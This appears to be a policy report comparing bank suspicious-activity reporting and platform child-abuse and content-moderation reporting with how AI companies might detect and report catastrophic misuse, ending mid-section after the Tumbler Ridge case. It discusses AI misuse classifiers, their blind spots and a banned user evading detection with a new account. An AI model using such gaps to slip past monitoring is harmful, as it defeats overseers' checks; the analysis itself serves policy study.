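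The report goes to the state's financial intelligence unit. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and the British one is part of the National Crime Agency. These units often combine the reports with other financial and administrative data to find leads for investigators, as Transparency International France's *Connecting the Dots* (2026) explains. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, since a criminal who knew of it could move the money or flee. US law protects banks from lawsuits over the reports they file.

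A British bank can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before it carries out a suspicious transaction. The agency took 2.8 days on average to decide in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the procedure kept a record £382.6 million from suspects. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that about 58,000 requests led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezes. That is roughly one measure for every 28 requests.

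### How many reports anyone uses

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). British firms filed 866,616 between April 2024 and March 2025, slightly below their 2021–22 peak of about 901,000. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* record that the agency passed 1,101 of the 2024–25 reports to counter-terrorism police, or about one in 790.

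The best-known figures on how often law enforcement follows up on banks' reports come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their own industry group. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4% of reports led law enforcement to contact the bank. If that share held for all 19 banks, law enforcement contacted them about roughly one alert in 625.

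The banks want lighter rules, so they have a reason to make the reports look useless. The 4% figure also leaves out investigators who read a report without contacting the bank. But the European police agency Europol described a similar pattern in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017), which found that about 10% of reports in the EU led to further investigation and that this share had not risen since 2006.

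Government auditors have struggled to find better statistics. FinCEN surveyed law enforcement agencies about its services each year from 2018 to 2022, but GAO found that only 2% to 10% of recipients responded. The US has no government-wide data on the outcomes of its investigations into illicit finance. ABA Banking Journal quotes an earlier GAO finding that agencies mostly do not record how they use banks' reports, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped.

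There is clearer evidence on reports of large cash transactions, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted about 167 million of them over ten years. Law enforcement had opened about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. If the threshold had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports a year since 2014. A fixed threshold for reporting AI training runs could go out of date much faster, because the cost of computing falls.

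FinCEN's own figures make the system look more useful. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases in 2025, and 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with some kind of bank report. At the FBI, 15.1% of active international terrorism investigations had a link to such reports. The 11.7% figure is more informative because it counts cases that investigators might otherwise not have opened. A link may mean only that a suspect's name appears in a report, and the bank may have filed that report after hearing that the police were interested.

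More reports do not clearly lead to more convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared reports filed in EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. Convictions appeared to rise with reports, though more slowly. But the relationship within countries was no longer statistically significant after controlling for changes over time that affected all the countries. The study counts only money laundering convictions, so it misses drug dealers and fraudsters whom the reports helped to catch. Even so, the average number of reports per person had more than tripled, so a large benefit should have been easier to see.

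### How much criminal money the system recovers

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the harshest assessment, dividing the criminal money that authorities recover by an estimate of all the money that crime generates. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures as about $3 billion recovered each year out of $3 trillion, or 0.1%, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

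Nobody knows how much money crime generates, and Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and the findings "cannot be definitive". But the conclusion about recovery does not depend on a precise total, because even if crime generated only $1 trillion, the authorities would recover just 0.3%. Europol's more recent estimate for the EU is higher but still under 2%, according to Mondaq's *Europol's first financial and economic crime threat assessment*. Pol's cost figure is harder to assess. The 19 banks in the industry survey, each with at least $50 billion in assets, together spent about $2.4 billion a year, less than a hundredth of Pol's worldwide total.

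Seizure figures also leave out deterrence and intelligence. The economist Előd Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum they clean. A drug gang that pays 10% loses that money even if the police never find the rest. Without controls, it could take its cash to a bank and avoid the fee. A report of suspicious activity can also help convict a trafficker whose money is long gone. Judge and Kashyap consider the present system an obvious improvement on having no rules, but think it falls far short of what is possible.

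Defenders of the system have not measured its deterrent effect either. Jensen and colleagues quote a review by Michael Levi and Peter Reuter, who called the system's success in suppressing crime "entirely a matter of speculation". Pol complains that governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime, so they have no agreed way to tell whether the policy works.

Authorities recover much more when a victim reports the crime. In 2025 victims of online fraud and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to a FinCEN rapid-response programme, and its partners froze half of that money. The victims and banks already knew that a crime had happened and which payment to trace. Banks that notice odd deposits and AI companies that notice odd questions about a virus don't know either of these things.

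### Why higher fines can reduce detection

A bank can be fined for missing a launderer but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled the consequences mathematically. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering, and decides whether to report it. The government cannot see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. If the government prosecutes a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

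Let α be the share of transactions that are money laundering and δ the probability that the signal is correct. When the signal is bad, the probability of laundering is:

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

With invented values of 1% for α and 90% for δ, this comes to 8.3%. When the signal is good, the probability is only 0.11%. The bank will report a transaction if the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report:

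probability of laundering × chance that the government uncovers an unreported case × fine > cost of a report

Suppose that a report costs $100 and that the government uncovers 5% of unreported cases. There are a million transactions, and the government has the staff to investigate 1,000 of them:

| Fine per missed case | What the bank reports | Cases the government finds |
|---|---|---|
| Under $24,000 | Nothing | About 10 |
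| $24,000 to about $1.8 million | The 108,000 transactions with a bad signal | About 83 |
| Over about $1.8 million | All one million | About 10 |

A moderate fine makes the reports informative, but an extreme fine leads the bank to report everything, which helps the government no more than picking transactions at random. Bankers call these "defensive reports", according to Jensen and colleagues. Each extra report makes the others less informative, but the bank does not bear that harm. Takáts therefore suggests lower fines and a fee for each report.

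He also found that the fine should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so it is more likely to discover a case that the bank failed to report. If the fine stayed the same, the bank's expected penalty would rise and could push it into over-reporting. A legislature that set enormous fines for missing a bioterrorist, because bioterrorism is so terrible, could get worse information.

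In the United States, fines and reports rose in the years up to 2006 while prosecutions for money laundering fell, which is consistent with the model. The Netherlands, where regulators relied more on education than on harsh penalties, had fewer reports and more convictions after a similar change in its rules. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and prosecutions can fall for reasons unrelated to reporting.

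The most direct test, however, found that inspections increased high-quality reports as well as weak ones. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the inspectors took some action against them. All the researchers worked at the Bank of Italy, one of the inspecting authorities, though they had unusually detailed data. Their result does not refute Takáts, whose model also predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive. Italian inspectors, who often sent a reprimand rather than a fine, may not have applied excessive pressure.

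The model probably exaggerates the harm from extra reports, because it assumes the government learns only whether the bank filed one. Real reports describe what the bank saw, and investigators can search them for a suspect by name. American agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025. Investigators who already have a name can find the right report among millions of useless ones, but to find an unknown plotter they have to read through those too.

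### Costs to innocent customers

Takáts mentions that even Bob Dole, a former US presidential candidate, was falsely reported for money laundering. For most customers, losing the account is a greater danger than prosecution. American banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each report, according to a Bank Policy Institute survey cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. At an assumed $50 an hour, one report would cost over $1,000, more than a bank is likely to earn from a small account. A bank that closes the account avoids both the work and the risk of a fine.

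The same calculation can lead banks to drop whole groups of customers, which is called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis in Britain used to support relatives at home. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, but a family sending $100 a month could hardly have afforded to go to court.

Some grounds for suspicion mainly affect migrants. FinCEN's *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* examined reports of possible human smuggling, nearly all of them from money-transfer companies and similar businesses. In 59% of their reports, these businesses said they filed partly because they could not verify that the sender and recipient were related. Innocent transfers can also meet this criterion, because people send money to friends, and relatives may have different surnames.

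Secrecy makes such mistakes hard to correct. If the bank closes the restaurant owner's account, she may never learn that the cash deposits were the reason, so she cannot tell anyone about the festival. She can complain about the closure, but not about a report that the bank is not allowed to disclose. The official figures don't show how often this happens, because FinCEN's annual review counts reports, searches and arrests, but not people whom banks wrongly reported.

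Judge and Kashyap see a three-way conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to banking. They think the US could improve on all three before having to choose between them. They also describe how prosecutors in the 1990s added money-laundering charges to minor drug cases, which led to much longer sentences. A law that makes AI companies watch for bioterrorists could likewise expand to lesser crimes, since the companies would already have the equipment and the duty to report.

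### TD Bank

A company may fail to monitor even when the law requires it. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the US to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities, including FinCEN. According to the US Justice Department, the bank's automatic monitoring did not cover 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts while executives held down spending on compliance.

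Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. The supervisors had the access and expertise to see the problem, but did not get it fixed for years. Punishment may frighten other banks into spending more. But punishment would come too late for the victims of a biological attack, and a small AI company might not survive long enough to pay.

The main failing at TD Bank was that most of its transactions bypassed the monitoring software. An inspector can measure this kind of gap before anything goes wrong, without knowing how many launderers a bank has missed. An AI regulator could similarly ask what share of a provider's traffic its classifiers scan, and what share investigators can read afterwards. Fining companies for poor coverage would also give them less reason to file weak reports than fining them for each missed case.

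### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The US has mostly been reducing the burden on business. In 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from a law that would have made them disclose their owners to the government, as PolicyRisk notes. The law was meant to unmask shell companies, which criminals use to pass know-your-customer checks. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that official searches of the ownership database had been falling. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators also told banks that they need not document every decision not to file a report. This saves banks work but makes it harder for inspectors to learn why a bank ignored a warning.

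FinCEN claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). That figure does not measure whether banks now catch more or fewer criminals. FinCEN has also proposed rules to complete its whistleblower programme. Such a programme would have been useful at a bank like TD, where employees could see what was going wrong.

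The EU is centralising supervision instead. Its Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and is due to supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms directly from 2028. AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group's horizontal analysis* mentions that the authority has also drafted common standards for reporting suspicions. The Egmont Group's analysis, which reviewed financial intelligence units in part of Europe, found that reports varied in quality and that police made limited use of the units' work. Common standards could improve the reports, but they will not increase the number of detectives available to read them.

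Britain charges regulated businesses a levy to pay for some of that follow-up. The largest firms paid £250,000 each in 2024–25, according to HM Treasury's *Economic Crime Levy Annual Report 2024-25*, and the money supports the police, prosecutors and the National Crime Agency. Large AI companies could pay for specialist investigators in the same way.

### From banks to AI companies

Detecting money laundering is much easier for banks than detecting catastrophic misuse is for AI companies. Money laundering is common, and every payment leaves a standard record of the amount, date, sender and recipient. Banks can compare new transactions with thousands of proven cases, yet they still file many reports that nobody follows up. AI companies have very few known attempts at catastrophic misuse to learn from, and an attacker's questions may look like a student's. Their one advantage is that text can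 reveal intent. A user may tell a chatbot what a piece of laboratory equipment is for, which the payment record would not show.

Terrorist financing is a closer comparison to catastrophic AI misuse than drug money is. The sums are small and often come from legal sources. The attacks of 11 September, for example, cost about half a million dollars. Banks might have trouble telling such payments from ordinary ones, just as AI companies have trouble telling a malicious user's questions from a scientist's.

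The incentive to over-report could be even stronger for an AI company than for a bank. If a company expected to lose $5 billion for failing to report a user who then carried out an attack, reporting a user with a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker would be worth up to $5,000 to it. False alarms already outnumber real plotters at any large AI service, and a law that punished only failures to report would add many more false alarms. A better law would also penalise careless reports and require the police to tell companies which reports had been useful. Representatives of financial institutions, including banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses, asked for such feedback in all seven of GAO's group interviews.

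An AI company can explain its suspicions more fully than a bank can. It could send the relevant conversation, its classifier's score and a reviewer's reasons, which would let the authorities rank reports by urgency. This would ease the problem in Takáts's model but give the state much more private information than a bank statement does.

Timing also matters more for AI misuse than for money laundering. A bank can sometimes freeze money after a suspicious transfer, but an AI company cannot take back an explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A money-laundering report may still help to convict someone after sitting unread for a month, whereas someone must read a report about a planned biological attack within hours. The receiving agency would therefore need experts on call and few enough reports for them to read them all.

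American banking law also lets the authorities send banks the names of people whom they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks must search for matching accounts. In 2025 the authorities made 1,065 such requests, only 58 of them about terrorism, and received 64,259 positive responses. Banks may also share suspicions with one another, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. Similar rules for AI companies would help catch a plotter who spreads questions across several services. Searches for named suspects would produce far fewer false alarms than scanning everyone, though a government could also use them to find out what its critics ask an AI model.

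## Reporting and appeal data from content moderation

Online platforms report what people write and upload, which is much closer to what an AI company sees than the payments that banks report. Platforms also hear appeals from users, so there are figures on how often they reverse their own decisions. The American system for reporting child sexual abuse has the longest record of companies searching users' files and passing what they find to the police.

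### From a matched image to a police officer

Online storage companies can detect abuse images by turning each uploaded file into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and comparing it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. The simplest hashes no longer match if someone resizes the picture, so many companies use tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which also recognises slightly altered copies.

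The company typically closes the account and sends a report to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which is a non-profit funded mostly by the federal government. NCMEC estimates the user's location and forwards the report, often to one of 61 regional police task forces. An officer there investigates, passes the case to local police or drops it. The officer may need a court order to learn who was using the internet address, and often a search warrant to open the file if nobody at the company has looked at it.

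US law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find but not to search for it, partly because courts might treat a compulsory search as a search by the government. The number of reports therefore varies widely between companies, and a low number may mean only that a company isn't looking. In 2023 Facebook filed 17.8 million reports, Apple 267 and Telegram none, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024).

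The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Five companies sent more than three-quarters of the reports. About 77% of all reports concerned users outside the United States, so NCMEC, an American non-profit, supplies leads to police in most of the world. It marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

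### What the totals count

The yearly total of reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but abuse did not fall by nearly half, because NCMEC had begun letting companies bundle many shares of one viral image into a single report. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents, according to NCMEC's *Our Impact*. If each report in 2023 covered one incident, bundling explains more than half of the drop. Weaker detection may explain some of the rest, since Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023 and can no longer scan their contents.

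Changes in the law can instead increase the number of reports. In 2024 Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, as well as abuse images. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Companies had presumably seen many such cases before without reporting them.

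AI has caused the most confusion. Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the last figure:

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with nothing police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
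| An unclear connection with AI | 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse images from a file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitative chats | 3,000 |

Amazon scanned data it planned to train AI on, found matches with known abuse images of real children, and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). For six months, newspapers and a US Senate press release treated an early count of AI-related reports, which included Amazon's, as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) blames both NCMEC, whose form had a single "Generative AI" box that could mean almost anything, and Amazon, which ticked it 380,000 times in half a year without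 explanation. Amazon later said it had deliberately made its matching tool over-inclusive, which produced many false positives. It also says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

Chatbot companies file far fewer reports. OpenAI sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, though it says several may concern the same user or image. More than half of the reports from xAI and from Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, lacked enough information to tell where the offence occurred. NCMEC says that xAI and Amazon have since improved. If experienced companies can misunderstand a form for reporting a crime with an established legal definition, reports of suspected bioterrorism will need a much clearer form.

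### Why police struggle to rank the reports

The best account of what happens to the reports comes from the Stanford Internet Observatory. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff and eight American police officers, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. When one group criticised another, the researchers asked the criticised group to respond. About a quarter of those approached agreed to talk. The companies that took part were probably more conscientious than average, and nearly all the American officers specialised in crimes against children, so conditions elsewhere may be worse.

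Officers complained about the number of reports, but they had more trouble telling which ones mattered. Two reports may each describe a user who uploaded a single image, with nothing to indicate that one will lead nowhere and the other to someone who is abusing a child. One report of a single image led to five arrests, including a man who was selling his own son for abuse. Yet one detective may have to handle 2,000 reports a year, and many officers no longer have time to investigate single images.

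Estimates of how many reports of online child abuse lead to an arrest in the US range from 5% to 7.6%. One task-force officer estimated that 3.8% of reports in his state in 2022 led police to rescue a child or help one who was being blackmailed. These are individual estimates, but they suggest that such reports are more often useful than banks' reports, only about 4% of which led law enforcement even to contact the bank. An abuse image is usually itself evidence of a crime, unlike an odd payment or a question about a virus.

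Companies cause some of the difficulty by leaving fields blank or failing to mark images that people share as jokes or in outrage. One platform automatically submitted many innocent files that its AI tool had flagged as abuse. NCMEC had told it about the errors so politely that staff understood the problem only when they heard NCMEC would name the company publicly. Like banks, companies also over-report because they fear terrible publicity as well as fines.

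NCMEC's technology is old, technology companies hire away its staff, and small platforms struggle to find out what makes a report useful. Its form had no structured field for conversations, which would make up most of an AI company's report on a suspected attacker. Companies had to paste chats into a general comment box or attach them as files.

The state causes other problems. Police forces have too few investigators and rarely tell companies what became of their reports. Until May 2024, the law required companies to keep the evidence for only 90 days, so it was sometimes gone before an officer asked for it. Congress then extended the period to a year. Congress also requires NCMEC to pass on reports even when its staff know they are useless. Grossman and colleagues describe the result as a "hot potato" dynamic, in which nobody wants to be responsible for holding back a report that could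 have saved a child.

Officers wanted companies to include their suspicions in their reports as well as the facts. One officer repeatedly received reports about accounts that appeared to have been hacked, but he felt obliged to investigate the owners because the platform never mentioned hacking. Some companies fear that a wrong guess would expose them to blame or ruin a prosecution. Others describe their suspicions and ask police to verify them, and officers found those reports exceptionally helpful. AI companies could do the same.

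### Known material and new material

Hash matching works well because people make the difficult judgment in advance. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025. Software then only has to recognise copies. A company can still get many false alarms if it sets the tool to accept loose matches, as Amazon did.

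The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, shows the strength and the limit of matching. The gunman broadcast the killings live on Facebook, whose automatic systems did not detect them. The first user report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Once Facebook had a copy to match against, it blocked 1.2 million uploads of the video within 24 hours, but another 300,000 copies got through and had to be removed later.

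Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 versions of the video with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Members add hashes of terrorist images and videos to a shared database, and each member decides what to do when it finds a match. The database helps small platforms most, since they cannot afford teams of terrorism specialists.

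Critics argue that the shared database can also spread one company's mistake to all the others. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, warned in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that such arrangements concentrate power over speech and make it harder to see who is responsible for a decision. Outsiders cannot inspect the entries, and a user whose video is removed may not know that another company classified it. The forum replies that members make their own decisions, but a small platform without reviewers may delete every match.

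Terrorist content is also harder to classify than child abuse images. A group that documents war crimes may post as evidence the same execution video that an extremist posts as propaganda, and both copies have the same hash. In 2020 the largest category in the database was glorification of terrorist acts, and whether a post fits that category often depends on who posted it and why.

Finding someone who is planning a biological attack is even less like matching content against a list. Anthropic's classifier for one known jailbreak works much like a hash list, but an attacker's questions may be new, or identical to a student's. Companies could usefully share known jailbreaks, since blocking one does little harm to innocent users. Sharing lists of suspected people is riskier, because one company's mistake could shut a scientist out of every leading model.

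### A father's photographs

Classifiers that look for new abuse images can make serious mistakes. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described one in August 2022. In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom Hill called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's cloud.

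Google flagged Mark's photos as child abuse and closed his account two days later. He lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because he used Google's mobile service. He explained the medical reason for the photos in an appeal, but Google rejected it.

The report reached the San Francisco police, who obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not tell Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, but Google refused to restore the account. Hill also found a father in Houston with a very similar story.

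Google stood by its decision. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and it pointed to a video in Mark's account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video showed his wife and son on an ordinary morning. A company may reasonably exclude people whom a court would not convict, because losing an account is a lesser penalty than prison. But in this case the police had examined far more evidence than Google's reviewers and found no crime, and Google did not have to give their conclusion any weight.

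The police were a better safeguard than the company's own appeals. They could clear Mark of a crime but could not restore his account. He considered suing but decided it was not worth the estimated $7,000. A virologist whom an AI company reported by mistake could end up in the same position. To prevent this, a law could require the company to reconsider a ban when the police clear the user, and to let someone outside the company decide the appeal.

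### Appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons for removing content or suspending an account, and to hear appeals. Users can then turn to an independent dispute body, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so this does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Eight large social media platforms alone recorded about 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025. At that pace they would make 2.5 billion in two years, and 50 million reversals would be about 2% of that total. The true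 error rate is probably between 2% and 30%.

Independent reviewers disagree with the platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre overturned 59% of the decisions for which it could examine the content. Most of these were complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up. The cases come from users who took the trouble to seek an outside review, so they are not typical either.

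In 72% of its decisions, however, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. These rulings may change nothing in practice. Users with suspended accounts fared worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed.

The centre would not have helped Mark even if he had lived in Europe, because it covers neither Google's storage service nor child abuse cases. The most serious accusations are therefore among the hardest to challenge. AI bans would also be difficult to review, because the evidence for suspending someone who asked about pathogens may be dangerous text that a company should not share freely. An appeal body for such cases would need specialists with security clearance and a legal right to see the conversation.

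### What accuracy figures hide

Since 2025 the EU has required platforms to publish their moderation data in a common format. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that this makes it easy to compare platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the first reports against a public database to which platforms must submit each decision, and found large contradictions. Snapchat's report counted 19.8 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contained only 0.7 million. X marked nearly all its database entries as the work of humans, although it had acted almost instantly.

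Platforms must also publish three measures of how well their automatic systems work. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
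| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Because most posts are harmless, Facebook can report 100% accuracy, after rounding, while missing nearly half of the posts that break its rules. Suppose that 100 posts in a million break the rules and a filter flags 54 posts, 52 of them correctly. It has missed 48 bad posts and wrongly flagged two harmless ones, but its accuracy is 99.995%. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate. An AI company could likewise advertise a detector as almost perfectly accurate even if it had never caught anyone plotting catastrophic misuse.

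The figures are not comparable across platforms either. If TikTok calculated all three from one sample, about 96% of the posts in it must have broken the rules. By the same calculation, at most about 1% of the posts in Facebook's sample did. The platforms evidently tested their systems on very different material, so TikTok's higher recall does not show that it catches more.

Reviewers can check a filter's precision fairly easily by looking again at what it flagged, but to estimate recall they have to search what it let through. Random sampling works for common violations such as insults, which will turn up often in a million posts, but a sample of a million AI conversations will almost certainly contain no plan for mass murder. Public totals can reveal that a company has stopped reporting or that its records conflict, but they are no substitute for testing filters with planted cases or giving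 inspectors access to the underlying files.

### A duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is the closest existing law to a duty to report catastrophic misuse. A hosting service, which stores information for its users, must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Article 18 doesn't require companies to search for evidence of such crimes, and another article of the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

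The German government calls the wording of Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) very vague in its *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*. BSA, the software industry's trade association, makes the same complaint in *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026). BSA asks how strong a suspicion must be and whether old threats count, and warns that companies may over-report because they would have to know the criminal law of 27 countries.

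Large platforms in Germany reported only 61 cases in a year to the federal criminal police (BKA), according to heise online's *BKA*. Perhaps few posts met the threshold, but the BKA thinks the platforms are doing too little. American companies send millions of reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) under a law that lists specific crimes, makes NCMEC the single recipient and sets fines for knowingly failing to report. The American system produces too many weak reports, while Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act may produce too few reports. A reporting duty for AI companies would need a defined list of dangers and a single specialist recipient.

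Outsiders can partly make up for inactive platforms. Specialist organisations known as trusted flaggers sent 6,073 of the 6,241 reports that the BKA's central hotline for illegal online content received in the second quarter of 2025, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by “trusted flaggers”*. Outsiders can find hate speech because it is usually public, unlike conversations with a chatbot.

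### When the rules change

Protection for users can change quickly when lawmakers or companies change the rules. EU privacy law allowed companies to scan private messages for child abuse only under a temporary exception, which ended in April 2026. Europol had warned that police would lose leads, according to Digital Watch's *Europol warns legal gaps could weaken child abuse detection online*. During a similar legal gap that began in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning European messages, and reports about EU users fell by more than half within months.

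Meta chose to make a larger change. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and allow more speech about topics such as immigration and gender. Its automated systems would focus on serious violations, including terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and Meta would generally act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. It said that it had been removing too much content, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes.

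Over the next three months, Meta appears to have given up some protection in exchange for fewer errors, according to its own figures. It reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. But violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose slightly. Because the service has billions of users, even these small percentages represent many views.

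Meta's figures for hate speech are less informative because the company defines hate speech by its own rules. A post that the new rules permit no longer counts as a violation, so the figures could improve even if users saw more abuse. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, avoided this problem by using the law as its standard. It reported illegal posts to several platforms and recorded what they did. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) found that Meta's platforms were removing less illegal content than before, while TikTok had improved slightly. The test cannot show that the January announcement caused the decline.

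Meta kept its automatic searches for the most serious material, so its experience does not suggest that AI companies would stop looking for bioweapons. But Meta changed the balance between missed harm and wrongful removal for billions of people without needing anyone's permission. A model provider that made its biology classifier less sensitive to please scientists would be making the same kind of choice, but the public would have no warning comparable to a rise in graphic posts if the provider went too far.

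## Cases in which a company had to decide

Platforms publish their moderation decisions as totals, but a few individual decisions by AI and cloud companies have become public, mostly because something went wrong. Outsiders can follow these decisions through letters, court filings and news reports.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. This is the best-documented case of a model provider deciding whether to report a user who later killed people, though the shooting was not catastrophic misuse, which would involve far more casualties.

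OpenAI's automatic system flagged the account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the Canadian government, says that employees debated a referral and that the company's leaders decided the case fell short of their threshold. People now suing OpenAI claim that two of the reviewers thought the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). No court has tested that claim.

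OpenAI gave its own explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. The company's vice president of global policy wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

The ban also failed to keep the user away. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed, and the company found it only after her name became public. OpenAI had banned her without making a referral, so it relied entirely on a measure that a user could get around by opening a new account.

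### The old threshold and the new one

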